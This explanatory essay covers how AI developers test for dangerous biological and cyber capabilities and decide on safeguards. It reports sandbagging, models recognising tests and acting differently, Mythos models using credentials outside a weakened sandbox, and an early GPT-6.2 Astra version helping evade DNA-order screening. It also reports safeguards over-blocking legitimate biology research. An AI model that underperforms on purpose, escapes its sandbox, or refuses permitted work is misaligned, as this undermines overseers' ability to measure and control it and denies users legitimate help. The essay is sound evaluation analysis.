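In August, NIST published another draft, on building tests for a particular purpose. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method in which an organisation starts from its own aims and combines several tests that each provide data on what it wants to measure. This method suits the designs above better than a single benchmark would. Advice from an international network of government testing bodies (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes the interpretation of results and tests of agents, which someone judging a dangerous capability would need most.

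Bean and colleagues give more help with validity. Their team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and produced a checklist with eight recommendations. Evaluators should:

- define what they want to measure
- keep unrelated skills from affecting the score
- choose a representative set of tasks
- acknowledge the limits of reused material
- check whether models have seen the questions
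- report uncertainty
- analyse the errors
- justify the claim that the test measures what it is supposed to

Formatting errors can distort any comparison of describing and doing. If a model fails because it put a correct answer in the wrong format, the score measures formatting. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries. They also cite Google DeepMind's work on dangerous capabilities as a useful example of error analysis. In that work, the highest scores came from outputs that the model was unlikely to produce, which showed that it could do the tasks but usually wouldn't succeed.

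Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 53% offered evidence that they measured what they claimed to, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. The review covers academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the tests that companies run on their own models. Its reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper, so these percentages are rough, but the shortage of realistic tasks is too large for their disagreements to explain.

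## Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A confirmed success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret, even when the test is well designed, because the model may have lacked the ability, refused, had the wrong tools or run out of time. Developers rarely have time to check every explanation before a release, so they have to choose safeguards on incomplete evidence.

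### Why a model may fail at something it can do

A model that refuses a question usually gets no marks for it, even if it knows the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and received no extra training, but OpenAI lets it answer more questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives both models' results on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. The two models know the same biology, so the gap between their scores does not reflect a difference in ability.

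OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" biological capability. The adjusted score is probably too high, since the model would surely get some of the refused questions wrong, but overestimating a capability is safer than underestimating it when the aim is to rule it out.

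A model can also fail because of its set-up. In 2025 SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs programs, when the product apparently changed. It began answering after about 15 seconds instead of working through long series of searches and calculations. It then scored below the older o3 on two small sets of biology questions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The testers noticed the change because it was obvious, but if the fault had been subtler, they might have concluded that the newer system was worse.

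The same system card describes a practice attack on a copy of a small online shop's network. No model OpenAI tested could finish it in 30 trials of each set-up, whether given only the goal or a rough plan as well. When OpenAI supplied part of the code needed, ChatGPT agent and two other models finished with high accuracy. An expert who could write that code would therefore get much more from the agent than the failures suggest, but would also need it less.

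Evaluators often make too few attempts to rule a capability out. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 31%. Too little computing can also hide a capability. AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved more of the institute's long tasks when it had no token limit.

When a model scores low, the hardest explanation to rule out is that it did badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Training could produce this behaviour by accident, for example if low scores on dangerous tasks had led to better outcomes for the model. A deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake, so evaluators can't tell them apart from the score. thezvi suspected GPT-6.2 Astra of holding back, more because of a general worry about sandbagging than because of the model's scores.

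### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested can hold back only then. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that signs that a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. More recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, also show such signs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These counts are probably too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

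A low score isn't suspicious just because the model recognized that it was being tested. Most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. Recognition is a bigger problem when evaluators want to know what a model *would* do rather than what it can do.

Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to have lost the ability, since Anthropic calls it its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Training may have made it better at respecting limits, or it may have recognised more of the scenarios as tests. The 3.1% therefore measures behaviour under test conditions and doesn't rule out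 the ability to break out. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' suspicions of being tested make their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testers and research into how the models work internally.

### Testing a version without safeguards

Evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance by rewording the task, improving the tools, allowing more attempts and computation, or training the model further. Developers can also give evaluators a version without safeguards, which evaluators call "helpful-only" or "railfree". OpenAI used helpful-only versions in several of its tests of ChatGPT agent, but still describes the results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because a different prompt, better software or a longer run might achieve more.

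SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) shows why it is useful to test several versions of a model. OpenAI trains the public model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers that block dangerous biological content. SecureBio tested versions that shared an underlying model but differed in these safeguards. In one test, an agent had to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

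| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|
| Three versions with all public safeguards | 100% |
| First version without classifiers | 2.1% |
| Updated version without classifiers | 100% |
| Version with neither kind of safeguard | 0% |

Someone who tested only the public versions would have seen no successes. The version without safeguards scored 69.8%, so the public versions failed because of their safeguards, not because they lacked the ability. GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.8% without safeguards, which suggests that the new model was no better at this task.

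The second row shows a separate problem. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test even without classifiers, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. It sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then helped, and SecureBio warns that help with the harmless version could still be useful for a harmful one. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it. The correction matters because a user might trick the classifiers, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers.

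A refusal rate can also go out of date. SecureBio now regularly tests models on 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some benign. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to 57% in early November. It is therefore sensible to repeat the test after release, even if nobody has announced a new model.

For tests of knowledge, SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score. Leaving them out could skew the score if a model refused mainly the hardest or mainly the easiest questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% by this method, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. The method seems to work well here, because four versions with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62%.

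Removing the safeguards deals with refusal but not with the other reasons for failure. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. It therefore had less than three weeks to find the model's best performance, whereas someone who stole the weights could keep trying for years.

### How developers have decided

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop outsiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic's policy requires a higher level of protection if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

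Anthropic explains in the accompanying report that it could not rule out the need because Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests. The tests mostly measured written output: answers to biology questions, designs for long virology tasks, and plans that people wrote with the model's help. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that the model had been better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons, and such advice is also written output.

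OpenAI faced a similar choice with ChatGPT agent two months later. It treats a model as "High" in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

The evidence consisted of written tests, sessions in which experts questioned the agent, and a few tasks on a computer. The results were mixed:

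- On questions about tacit knowledge and failed experiments, every model beat the 63% that marked the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, but none reached the 80% that experts got by consensus.
- On questions about faulty protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than the other models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
- Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They gave it about 7.7 out of 10 for success on the tasks they tried, but warned that its errors could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

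An outside reviewer, ailabwatch, judged in *ChatGPT Agent* that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI acted because earlier models had already been close to the threshold. It argued that each improvement might look minor, but several together could take a model past the threshold. This is a good reason not to wait for a dramatic jump, but it gives no way to tell which small improvement takes the model past the threshold.

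OpenAI repeated the precautionary wording for GPT-5's reasoning model but dropped it in the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, where it stated that the tests had met its threshold for High and fallen below the next one, Critical. OpenAI also classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the evidence is much more direct. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In the same tests, it failed all 15 of the hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. OpenAI was right to base the rating on the confirmed successes despite those failures, because an attacker can choose an easier target.

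Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds Anthropic now uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Later in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic did so because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

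Those weaknesses had appeared mainly in written plans that experts developed with Mythos 5.1. A specific weakness that recurs when a model is performing as well as it can is better evidence of inability than a low score, because it explains the failure. It is still not conclusive, because an expert who knows that a model gets quantities wrong can check them.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Expert teams had worked with the model on difficult scientific problems and submitted reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the conclusion but asks what score would have triggered the threshold. This complaint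 is reasonable, since Anthropic had set limits in advance for its 2025 plan-writing trial, which let outsiders see how close Opus 4 came to them.

### Acting early or waiting for physical proof

All of these biology decisions relied heavily on text, so a critic can argue that they exaggerate the danger. CSIS supports this view by contrasting two results. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as people with only the internet. (If 10% succeed without the model, about 34% succeed with it.) But in the 153-person laboratory trial, models had no significant effect on whether novices finished the core tasks. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement.

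Safeguards also hinder people who intend no harm. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, on average in less than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, and a biologist would presumably run into the safeguards far more often than a novelist. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% two months later to reduce false alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology. A cut of that size suggests that most of the original blocks were unnecessary. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. In cybersecurity, OpenAI concedes that its restrictions on GPT-6.2 get in the way of some legitimate research.

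Developers can reduce these drawbacks by giving vetted users more access. Biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI requires applicants to have a legitimate mission, a credible use and control over who can use the model. An established laboratory can probably meet these requirements, but it is harder for someone who works alone.

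The argument for acting before a physical trial proves a capability is that the proof arrives too late. The laboratory trial's results appeared six months after it ended, so anyone who waited for them would have judged new models by older ones, which made mistakes that newer models avoid. The trial was also too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success, so the same result from a trial of the newest models would not have shown that they were safe.

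Developers need time to get safeguards working, too. Anthropic gave this as a reason for introducing ASL-3 before it was sure that Opus 4 needed it. One OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) thought that, despite the uncertainty, releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers.

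The case for acting early is convincing when a safeguard blocks a narrow set of requests and the developer can easily remove it, but weaker when the safeguard blocks most of a scientific field. Precautions can also outlast the uncertainty that justified them. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but a company has little reason to spend months showing that an old model was harmless.

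### A rule for deciding

Much of this disagreement is about costs and probabilities, and a simple rule can make it more explicit. A developer should add a safeguard if

P × H > C,

where P is the probability of a disaster that the safeguard would prevent, H is the harm such a disaster would do, and C is the cost of the safeguard.

Suppose a developer is considering a filter that costs $10 million a year, mostly in lost work for biologists. All the numbers are invented. If the model is capable, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use it to cause a disaster that does $100 billion of harm. The filter would stop 80% of such attempts. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a model that passed the written test had a 28% chance of being capable. P is therefore 0.28 × 0.001 × 0.8, or about 0.02%, and the filter prevents an expected $22 million of harm a year.

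| Test results | Chance that the model is capable | Expected harm prevented per year | Add the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the written test | 3% | $2 million | No |
| Passes the written test | 28% | $22 million | Yes |
| Passes the written test, fails the end-to-end test | 11% | $9 million | No, but only just |
| Passes both tests | 85% | $68 million | Yes |

The last two rows assume that, among capable models and among incapable ones, success on one test says nothing about success on the other.

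With these numbers, a developer whose model passes the written test should add the filter immediately, run the end-to-end test, and consider removing the filter if the model fails it. If the end-to-end test took six months, waiting for it without a filter would save $5 million but incur about $11 million in expected harm. Weak evidence is enough to justify the filter because it is worth its price whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 12.5%.

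The same evidence would not justify withholding the model if that cost $1 billion a year, because the expected harm would be only $100 million even if the model were certainly capable. People who want a test that could justify drastic measures therefore also have to agree on how much those measures would cost and how much harm they would prevent.

The tests provide evidence for only one of the numbers, the chance that the model is capable. Someone has to estimate the others from sources such as the history of terrorism and the cost of past epidemics, and two people who agree about every test result can reach opposite decisions if these estimates differ. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 10,000, the filter would prevent only $2 million of expected harm and would not be worth adding. If a disaster would cause $10 trillion of harm, as a severe pandemic might, the written test alone would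 justify withholding the model.

The rule also counts a small chance of a catastrophe as equal to a certain loss of the same average size, though some people would give up more to avoid the catastrophe. It doesn't account for the filter burdening mostly the biologists while everyone shares the benefit. The 80% also depends on what else is available to attackers. If they could get the same help from another company's model, the filter might prevent hardly any attacks, however well it worked.
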